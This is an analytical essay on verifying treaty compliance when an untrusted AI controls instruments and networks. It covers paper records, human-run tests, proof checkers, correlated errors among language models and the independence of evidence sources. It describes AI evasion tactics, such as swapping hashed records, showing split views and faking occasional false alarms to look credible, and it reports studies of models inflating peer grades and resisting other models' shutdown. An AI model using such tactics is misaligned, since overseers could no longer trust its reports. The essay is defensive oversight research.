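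A broken hash function also does more damage to old records than a broken signature method does to a signature somebody has timestamped. Bayer and colleagues point out that if people timestamped a signed document before anyone could forge the signature, the signature is still good evidence. But if the hash function behind the timestamps fails, all the old timestamps become doubtful. People can renew them by hashing each document and its certificate together with a stronger function, as long as they do so before the old one fails. (The 1991 paper had wrongly suggested that renewing the certificate alone was enough.)

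It is hard to know when to renew. Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government about what their models had found, but an AI that wanted to falsify its records would keep such a discovery to itself, and people might be relying on that AI for advice about which hash functions were safe. People would do better to use two unrelated functions from the beginning, such as SHA-256 and SHA-3, and publish both roots. Swapping a record would then require two versions that collide under both functions.

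People outside the companies and the government already have a mild form of this problem. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) says that, as he understands it, those who know the details of the December discoveries are sworn to secrecy, which leaves everyone else to work from hints.

### Paper

| Protection | If the AI can forge signatures | If the AI can find hash collisions |
|---|---|---|
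| Root printed in a newspaper | Still works | The AI can swap a record for one it prepared earlier |
| Log with witnesses | The AI can show people different logs | The AI can swap records even if every witness is honest |
| Signed photographs | The AI can sign any picture | One signature may fit two pictures |
| Readings printed in full, in many places | Still works | Still works |

Printing the readings themselves requires no cryptography. The highest daily reading from each of 100 samplers comes to 36,500 numbers a year, which would fit on eight pages at 5,000 numbers a page. Printing every minute's readings would take about 29 pages a day. A few libraries could store that, but it would be hard to search without scanning it into a computer.

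Someone who wants to alter a printed record has to physically reach the copies. In 1954, after the Soviet security chief Lavrenty Beria was executed, the publishers of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* sent subscribers replacement pages, including material on the Bering Sea, and told them to cut out his entry. Copies of the original survived, and the request drew attention to the change.

If the AI secretly replaced the volumes in 80 of 100 libraries, an inspector who compared five copies chosen at random would have a 68% chance of finding a mismatch. Comparing ten would raise the chance to about 90%.

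Paper can also have a split view. An AI that ran the printing presses could deliver one edition to the inspectors' city and another elsewhere. If it also ran the telephone network, it could alter what readers told each other. Somebody would have to carry a copy to another city and compare the two editions by eye to catch the difference.

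## Could people keep science and measurement they can run without AI?

Paper can preserve a reading, but someone still has to take it and work out what it means. In some fields people do this themselves or could easily go back to doing it, but in others AI already does much of the measuring and interpreting.

### How much already passes through AI

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put an AI model into daily use on February 25, 2025, but it still runs its older model, which calculates the weather from the laws of physics (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the AI model's errors are 5 to 15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead. For rain, this gives up to an extra day of warning. The physics model still gives finer detail. Forecasters could still forecast without the AI model, and they know roughly how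 much accuracy they would lose.

Google now shows AI-written summaries above many of its search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches. Summaries appeared for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the pages it cited. The pages contradicted 4.1% of the claims and did not address another 7.0%, at least in the text the researchers could retrieve.

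In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of those surveyed used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Across 27 countries and territories, about 9% of respondents used chatbots for news and 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original articles, so more than half of the chatbot users did so less often. Users had reason to check the original articles. For EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters examined more than 3,000 chatbot answers and found a significant problem in 45% and major inaccuracies in 20%. The study tested 2025 models, and current ones may do better.

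Most scientific papers are written with help from AI. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates the share by counting words that language models overuse. For example, earlier trends suggested that "these" would appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. AI must therefore have helped with at least 17 of every 67 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word, or 25%. Combining many such words gave an estimate of 89% for full papers. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its old trend, but some writers have picked up the models' style and others avoid it. For astronomy, *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) gives 87% in the first half of 2026, up from 20% in 2024.

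Using AI to word a paper does not give it control over what a telescope records, but some authors evidently rely on AI for more than wording. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers in four large collections cited 146,932 nonexistent works in 2025. Anyone can look up a reference without understanding the subject, so each of these citations suggests that neither the author nor a reviewer checked it.

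Reviewers use AI too. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a finding in *Nature* that AI had written 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. That figure came from Pangram, a detector that is itself an AI. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that Pangram independently flagged 50 of the 58 reviews that authors had said were AI-written.

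In software, Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the AI-generated share at three times its 2024 level. The share is lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) mentions a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of recent American functions in the Python language on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

### Results that arrive faster than people can read them

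On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model that solve or make progress on 372 problems (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). If a mathematician needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 16 working years. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model used an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

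A computer can do part of the checking. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's mathematical results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. For the rest, a person has to read the argument. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

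Programmers have a similar backlog. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. When AI agents wrote more of the code, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the firms' output rose less than their programmers' productivity. A firm can relieve this bottleneck and save money by letting AI do the reviews as well, but then people no longer see for themselves whether the code is sound.

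### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that many small decisions like this could cost people control of their economies, cultures and governments, even if no AI tried to seize it. Institutions have served people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. Anyone who keeps people in a job that AI does more cheaply risks losing to a competitor who doesn't. Losing control in one area also makes it harder to keep in the others. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies depends less on its voters.

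In the nerve-agent case, people might lose the use of the samplers without the AI having to take them away. The last human chemist could retire, and the inspectorate might decide that a replacement was too expensive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this argument and a related one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because a slow decline gives people time to notice and react. They can still vote, strike, tax and pass laws while losing influence, and a crisis might turn them against AI long before they lost the means to restrict it. AIs that served their owners well could also warn them. Anyone who expects the decline to continue to the end has to explain why all these responses would fail or come too late.

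People can avoid this outcome, as the objection suggests, only if they notice the decline. If AI compiles the statistics on employment, public health and treaty compliance, a slow loss of control may not show up in them. A warning from an AI is useful only if people have reason to think the AI is honest. Reacting in time therefore depends partly on measurements people can still make themselves.

### What skill survives

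People may lose the ability to measure things long before they lose the equipment. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after. But the study didn't randomly assign patients, and the two periods fell in different seasons, so a change in the patients might explain some of the drop.

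Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
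| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The trial found no lasting loss of skill, but it could have missed one. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

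Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using it altogether. An inspector who normally relied on AI but occasionally had to work without it would be more like the Polish doctors.

Pilots have long worked with automation. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported testing 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still control the plane by hand, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. The study was small and had no earlier test of the same pilots for comparison.

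In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported on 126 pilots who flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots strayed farther from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Automation may not be the main reason, since long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings.

If inspectors are like Casner's pilots, they will remember how to wipe a surface and seal a sample bag, but they will be slower to notice that a result makes no sense. Their training should include faulty instruments and misleading samples. None of these studies covers people who learned the job with AI from the start. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial.

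### Units nobody can tamper with

Science that people could run themselves would start with units of measurement. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and its official copies drifted apart by around 50 micrograms. Defining a unit by an object also gives whoever guards that object some influence over every measurement that uses the unit.

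On May 20, 2019, the international system of units, or SI, began defining its units by fixed values of seven constants. The second depends on a frequency of the cesium atom, the meter on that frequency and the speed of light, and the kilogram on both of those and the Planck constant, 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Anyone with the right equipment can reproduce these units without asking for access to a reference object.

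One way to reproduce the kilogram is with a Kibble balance, which hangs a coil of wire in a magnetic field and uses it twice:

1. To weigh a mass m, the operator runs a current I through the coil until the magnetic force holds the mass up against gravity, g. Then m × g = B × L × I, where B is the strength of the field and L the length of the wire.
2. The operator removes the mass, moves the coil at a speed v and measures the voltage V that this produces. Then V = B × L × v.

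B and L are hard to measure accurately, but their product is the same in both steps and cancels out:

m = V × I / (g × v)

If a current of 19.62 milliamperes holds up the mass, and moving the coil at 2 millimeters per second produces 1 volt, the mass is 1 × 0.01962 / (9.81 × 0.002) = 1 kg. Quantum devices tie the electrical measurements to the Planck constant.

The best Kibble balances are accurate to about one part in 100 million, but they fill a room and need specialists to run them. In 2015, researchers at NIST described one built largely of Lego bricks that could weigh a few grams to within 1%. That level of accuracy would be enough for an inspector checking whether a truck is 10% heavier than its declared weight.

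### Instruments, people and messages

People can't tell a nerve-agent precursor from sugar with a scale, so they also need chemical tests. Nerve agents work by blocking an enzyme that the nervous system needs. The US Army's M256 detector kit contains an enzyme of this kind and a chemical that the enzyme turns blue. The test spot turns blue in clean air, but not if a nerve agent has blocked the enzyme. A soldier can get a result in about 20 minutes and read it by eye, and the kit needs no battery.

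Because the kit tests what a substance does, it could detect a nerve agent that no human chemist had ever described. It is less sensitive than a laboratory, however, and some pesticides also block the enzyme. (Tests that need electronics could use old chips or simple circuits that people can inspect.)

The staff would need regular practice and some way to tell whether they were getting worse. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a team's detection rate had fallen from 95% to 90%, its managers would need about 430 planted samples before the decline and 430 after. A small inspectorate could therefore take years to detect such a decline.

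Inspectors also have to report what they find. Shortwave radio can cross continents without satellites or cables, because the upper atmosphere reflects it, but an AI could broadcast false messages. To guard against this, the inspector and her headquarters share a printed list with two random four-digit numbers for each sampler and each night, one meaning "clean" and the other "alarm". She transmits the one that applies. To replace her alarm with an all-clear, an AI would have to guess the other number, with a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Codebreaking can't improve those odds because the numbers are random. The AI could still jam the signal, so headquarters has to treat silence as an alarm.

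A year's list for 100 samplers would contain 73,000 numbers and fill about 15 pages at 5,000 numbers a page. People would have to generate the numbers by rolling dice and carry the list by hand. Reading one four-digit number per sampler over the radio each night would take only a few minutes.

### Proof checkers short enough to read

*From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify every result. The proof-checking system Lean helps because people don't have to trust most of it. Its creator, de Moura, emphasizes its small trusted kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is valid (*Lean*, 2026). Mathematicians can also export a proof and check it with a different program.

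The kernel of HOL Light, an older proof system, is only about 400 lines of code, and one checker for Metamath, another proof system, is about 350. A programmer could study either in a day or two and write her own version. People could then accept a million-line proof from an AI they distrusted, as long as they trusted the computer that ran the checker.

People would still have to read the statement being proved. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose an AI proves that the permitted amount of a chemical minus the amount produced is never negative. If the amounts are natural numbers, this is true of any factory, including one that makes 500 kg when the limit is zero. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't show that the factory complied. When Leech and colleagues wrote about OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that its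 Lean statements matched the original problems. Comparing a page of definitions with a problem is much less work than checking a long proof, but it requires someone who understands both.

### Sextants and radio towers

People have sometimes kept or revived an old method in case the new one failed. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in 2006, when ships relied on GPS satellites. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disrupt the satellites.

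The new course took only three hours, or about 3,000 hours of student time for a class of 1,000. A navigator also needs a sextant, an accurate clock and tables of star positions, which people can print years in advance. With these she can find her position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to a few meters. That is good enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbor in fog. Three hours is too little to make anyone proficient, so crews would have to keep practicing. The revival was easier because the gap had lasted only nine years and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject.

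A backup with its own transmitters costs more. In February 2010, the US Coast Guard began shutting down Loran-C, a chain of radio towers that ships and aircraft had used before GPS. The government expected to save $190 million over five years. In 2019, a study sponsored by NIST estimated that losing GPS for 30 days would cost the United States about $1 billion a day, so the five years of savings would equal the losses from less than five hours without GPS. Loran-C was less accurate than GPS and would have prevented only some of those losses, but even a small share would have been large compared with its budget. Britain switched off its own Loran transmissions at the end of 2015, then in 2025 announced £71 million to develop a modern version.

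Officials can see what a backup costs every year but not what it saves until the main system fails. An inspectorate that had human chemists repeat the AI's work would look wasteful for the same reason, particularly if their results always matched the AI's. ECMWF's physics model is safer from budget cuts because forecasters still use it every day for things the AI does less well. The inspectorate would probably last longer too if its chemists had routine work of their own, such as testing drinking water.

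### Which questions could people answer themselves?

| Question | What people could use | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is there nerve agent in the air at the fence? | Enzyme tests | Very faint traces, or harmless ingredients that someone mixes elsewhere |
| Is raw material going missing? | Scales, tank gauges and their own delivery records | Small losses in a large plant |
| Is a building in use at night? | Thermometers, electricity meters and observers | What it is making |
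| Does a proof establish the stated theorem? | A short proof checker | Whether the theorem describes the real factory |
| Is a data center training a forbidden AI? | Electricity meters, which show its size | What it is computing |
| Does the AI intend to keep the agreement? | Tests of its behavior | Motives that only AI-built tools might reveal |

Without AI, people are best at detecting violations that move a lot of material or have an effect they can test directly. They have the most trouble when the violation consists of information, as in a data center, or when the evidence is a faint pattern across millions of readings. For example, tracing a chemical back to a factory hundreds of kilometers away takes a detailed model of the wind. A physics model whose equations people can read might do this, but it needs a large computer and observations from many places.

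People could still use an AI to tell them where to look. Suppose five of 10,000 drums contain something forbidden. A chemist who can test only 100 drums at random has about a 5% chance of finding one of the five. If an AI flags a particular drum, she can open it to check. But if the AI says all the drums are clean, she can only test at random again, with the same 5% chance. Human testing can therefore confirm an AI's claim that something is forbidden much more easily than its claim that nothing is.

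How confident people could be without the AI's reassurances depends on how many violations would leave traces they could recognize. In the earlier example, people who were initially 60% confident of compliance and required 90% needed a test that caught at least five of six violations to approve on their own evidence. Suppose their tests catch 90% of the violations that human chemists know how to look for, and none of the others. They can reach 90% confidence only if at most about 7% of violators would use a method that human chemists don't know to look for. If 20% would, clean results raise people's confidence only to 84%. The share of violators using such methods would probably grow as the AI learned chemistry that no human had worked out, and people would have little basis for estimating it.

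## When do several sources count as independent?

If people's own tests catch too few violations, they can add other sources of evidence, such as scales at the factory gate, satellite pictures and a second AI to study the results. How much this helps depends mostly on whether a violator could fool all the sources at once.

### The joint-control limit

Suppose there are five channels, each of which always reveals a violation unless the violator controls it, and never gives a false alarm. A violator has a 50% chance of controlling each one. If those chances are independent, the violator controls all five with probability 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. Five clean readings then have a likelihood ratio of 32 and raise belief in compliance from 60% to 98%. But if all five readings travel over one network, and a violator would control them by taking over that network, the ratio is only 2 and belief rises only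 to 75%.

More generally, let c be the probability that a violator controls all the channels at once. By the same reasoning as for the 1/p limit on a single channel, the likelihood ratio of a full set of clean readings cannot exceed 1/c, however many channels there are.

The table assumes that a violator without joint control has an independent 50% chance of controlling each of n channels, so the ratio is 1 / [c + (1 − c) × 0.5ⁿ].

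| Chance of joint control (c) | Ratio with 5 channels | Ratio with 10 channels | Ceiling 1/c | Highest possible belief, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,024 | none | no limit |
| 1% | 24.4 | 91.2 | 100 | 99.3% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 19.6 | 20 | 96.8% |
| 10% | 7.8 | 9.9 | 10 | 93.8% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 75% |

With ten channels and c at 5%, adding ten more raises the ratio from 19.6 to 20, while halving c raises it to 38.5. A verifier who wants to go from 60% to 95% confidence needs c to be below about 8%, however many channels it adds.

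The same limit applies to police line-ups. *Too good to be true* (2016) models a line-up that may be biased against the suspect, so that witnesses tend to pick him whether or not he is guilty. In the model, if the chance of bias is 1%, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95% certain.

Perfect agreement can count against compliance. The sampler in the earliest example gave a false alarm 2% of the time, so a complying party has only a 4.9% chance of 149 clean readings in a row. If a violator has a 5% chance of being able to fake them all, it is slightly more likely than a complying party to produce the unbroken run. A careful AI would avoid such a run by faking an occasional false alarm.

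### What agreement between witnesses proves

Philosophers have studied how much to believe several unreliable witnesses who agree. Suppose some missing drums are in one of 20 warehouses. Each witness has a 20% chance of knowing which one and otherwise names a warehouse at random. So a witness names the right warehouse 24% of the time and any particular wrong one 4% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6.

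One witness who names warehouse 7 raises its probability from 5% to 24%. A second who independently names it raises the probability to 65%, and a third to 92%, even though each witness was probably guessing. If the second and third are only repeating what the first told them, the probability stays at 24%.

If none of the witnesses knows anything, each has a ratio of 1. The product of their ratios is also 1, so their agreement is pure coincidence. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, considers people who have only untrustworthy sources and must go by how well the reports fit together. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, lists proofs by Michael Huemer, by Olsson, and by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that, under certain conditions, such a fit cannot make a claim more probable. Independent agreement can multiply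 the sources' credibility only if they already have some.

*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) points out that agreement on incidental details is an exception. If two strangers both mention that the truck had one broken headlight, they probably saw the same truck, but it's also possible that somebody wrote both statements. An AI that ran the telephone network could easily mention the broken headlight in two invented calls.

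Bovens and Hartmann argue in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no general ranking of coherence, or how well reports fit together, works for sets of every size. A more coherent set of reports is not always more credible, even if the sources are equally reliable and the contents equally plausible beforehand. A verifier therefore still has to estimate how reliable the sources are.

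Bovens and Hartmann also obtained a result that seems to favor fewer instruments. Their model in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* assumes that an instrument either works or gives results unrelated to the facts. Suppose a sampler has a 20% chance of working perfectly, and otherwise reads clean at random 20% of the time. Two clean readings from the same sampler have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one each from two samplers have a ratio of only 5.06. Repeating the reading is better here because a sampler that gives random results would probably not read clean a second time.

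A sampler under a violator's control gives consistent readings, so repeating them adds no evidence. Suppose 80% of samplers don't work and always read clean. Clean readings from one sampler then favor compliance by a ratio of 1.25, however often people read it, while clean readings from two independent samplers favor it by 1.56. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* models bad instruments that can be biased, though not completely, and finds that one instrument beats two in considerably fewer cases. People checking a deceiver should normally prefer a second instrument to more readings from the first.

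### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tested independence directly in N-version programming, where separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. The method is most reliable if the versions fail independently.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, and did not allow them to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

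Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as independence would predict. A program from California failed 936 tests, including all 323 that a program from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once in a million tests.

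The students had not copied from each other, but several had made the same subtle mistakes. One was comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

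Advocates of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's study. The two answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined only the statistical independence of failures and had never concluded that the method was useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents from several companies that wrote in three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests, at least two failed together on 429 of a million later tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake, regardless of company or language.

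Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. If 10% of each pump's failures come from something that also stops the other, such as a flood, both fail about once in 10,000, and adding a third pump in the same room hardly reduces the risk of losing them all. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi left only one of the plant's emergency diesel generators supplying power.

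People can rarely measure the risk of joint failure well. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail. A verifier estimating c has a similar problem. If a team of hired attackers made 300 independent attempts to take over every channel and failed each time, that would be good evidence that c was below 1% for attackers of their ability, but little evidence about c for a more capable AI.

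### Language models make the same mistakes

People who distrust one AI may want to ask several. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

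In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who bought both would hardly have got an independent second opinion.

More recent models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

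Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation r, the formula is:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

The three judges count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure measures statistical information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

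Other studies give similar results. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models' verdicts are worth about 1.6 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.83 for numerical estimates by 15 small models, or about 0.65 when extreme cases count for less.

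A majority vote can be worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would have included a right answer about as often, so that figure doesn't show that the vote wasted knowledge the group had.

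Weaker models can add more variety than another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found that six leading models counted as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five much less accurate open-weight models doubled this to 3.8. When all 11 voted, they were right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A verifier might therefore keep some old models for the same reason it might keep old compilers. It could treat their disagreement as a reason to look more closely, without letting them outvote a better model.

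### Rival AIs as checks

Suppose people ask a second AI, from another company, to check the one that runs the factories. The second AI could fail to report a violation for three different reasons.

An AI inspector may not recognize a violation by the AI it is checking, because both learned chemistry from much the same texts. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models used as judges gave weaker models too much credit, since a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. An AI inspector could likewise pass a dangerous process because it shares the other AI's false belief that the process is safe.

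The evidence may also be false before the second AI sees it. If the second AI reads the first AI's samplers, it checks only the interpretation of their readings. Even if it has its own samplers, they may contain chips from factories that the first AI runs.

Finally, two sources may collude. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments in which models from several developers acted to protect another model from being shut down, though nobody had told them to. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), this included inflating the scores of models they were supposed to grade, and some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. The situations were staged, so they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but they make it unsafe to assume that AIs from different companies will report on each other.

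If each of these three problems has an independent 10% chance of hiding a violation, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A clean report from the second AI then has a likelihood ratio of at most 3.7, which raises belief in compliance from 60% to at most 85%. A third and fourth AI with the same training, suppliers and loyalties would add almost nothing.

Opposed interests can help prevent collusion. Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the first AI, and any rival that proves it earns a reward of 3. The first AI could afford to bribe three rivals at 3 each, but not four. People can raise the reward or add rivals until bribing them all costs more than the violation is worth. They would need to pay only for evidence they could confirm, because otherwise a rival would profit from false accusations.

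This fails if the rivals have violations of their own to hide, because they can then agree to keep quiet about each other's violations without any payment. Such deals are hard to detect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that shared training data can make AIs look as if they are coordinating when they are not. Two clean reports might mean that both AIs were honest, that both missed the violation or that both were lying.

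A reward also does nothing about the first two problems. Competing senders reveal the most when a rival badly wants the factories shut, but even that rival can't report a chemical it doesn't recognize or a reading it never received.

### Six ways to check a data center

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six "largely independent" ways for states to check whether other states or companies are following rules on large-scale AI. It defines large-scale as work that keeps thousands of high-end chips busy for months. Many of the technologies involved do not exist yet or need much more testing.

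| Approach | What it observes | Whom people must trust | What could defeat it along with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Code and data, through records the chips sign | Chip designers and manufacturers | A hidden flaw in widely used chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Makers of the taps and of the computers that analyze the data | A flaw in the analysis computers, or data centers nobody knows about |
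| Analog sensors | Power use, heat and other physical signs of how hard the chips are working | Makers of the sensors and of the computers that rerun samples of the declared work | The same as for network taps |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees see | Employees who would speak up, and whoever receives their reports | A small, loyal staff, or no human staff |
| Interviews | Contradictions and slips in what employees say | Interviewers, and employees' inability to keep up a lie | The same as for whistleblowers |
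| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, secret sources and material from hacked computers | The agency and its analysts | AI control of the networks or of the analysis |

The chips offer the most complete view but may be the hardest to secure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in certain Intel and AMD security technologies. Taps and sensors can go on separate, simpler devices that both sides examine. But sensors are less precise. Their readings are used to compare the total work the chips seem to be doing with the work the owner declared, so a small violation could fall within the margin of error.

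The six sources are only partly independent, because the first three all depend on computer hardware and the other three mostly on people. If a violator had a separate 50% chance of defeating each one, six clean results would have a likelihood ratio of 64 and raise belief in compliance to 99%. If instead one flaw defeated all the hardware and one fact about the staff defeated everything else, each with a 50% chance, the ratio would be 4 and belief would reach only 86%. The true ratio is probably between 4 and 64, since a power meter and a network tap don't fail in all the same ways.

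Some connections between the approaches make cheating harder. A state that wanted to tamper with chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might talk. One expert told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design. The whistleblower program therefore also protects the hardware, and lowers c.

That protection weakens as AI replaces the staff. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini. If AIs did all that work, whistleblowing and interviews would reveal little, and intelligence agencies would have fewer people to recruit. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but acknowledge that someone could remove this behavior or never install it. If the AI engineers are copies of the party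 being checked, their failure to report violations is no evidence of compliance.

### Tracing each piece of evidence

People can look for such connections by asking who made each source's instrument and who moved, stored and interpreted its result. For the nerve-agent factories, the answers might look like this.

| Evidence | Who made the instrument? | Who moved the result? | Who stored it? | Who interpreted it? |
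|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air sampler at the vent | The AI | The AI | The AI | The AI |
| Scales at the gate | Human engineers | The AI | Inspectors, on paper | A human clerk |
| Satellite picture | A foreign space agency | The AI | Inspectors, on film | A human analyst |
| Rival AI's air sensor | The rival's developer | The AI | The rival | The rival |
| Enzyme test at the fence | A human-run factory | A courier | Inspectors, on paper | A human chemist |

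The AI appears in the rows for four of the five sources, and one appearance is enough to falsify a result. Because it already runs the network, it can control those four together, so five clean results are no stronger evidence than the enzyme test alone. This is easily fixed for three of the four, which pass through the AI only on the way to the inspectors. Sending those results by courier would leave four sources outside its direct control, whereas installing a better vent sampler would still leave only the enzyme test.

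The next step is to ask the same questions about everyone named in the table. The space agency's cameras and the rival's sensor might use chips from the AI's factories, and the human chemist might use the AI's reference library. People can stop when they reach something they can check by hand, such as a spring scale or a color change.

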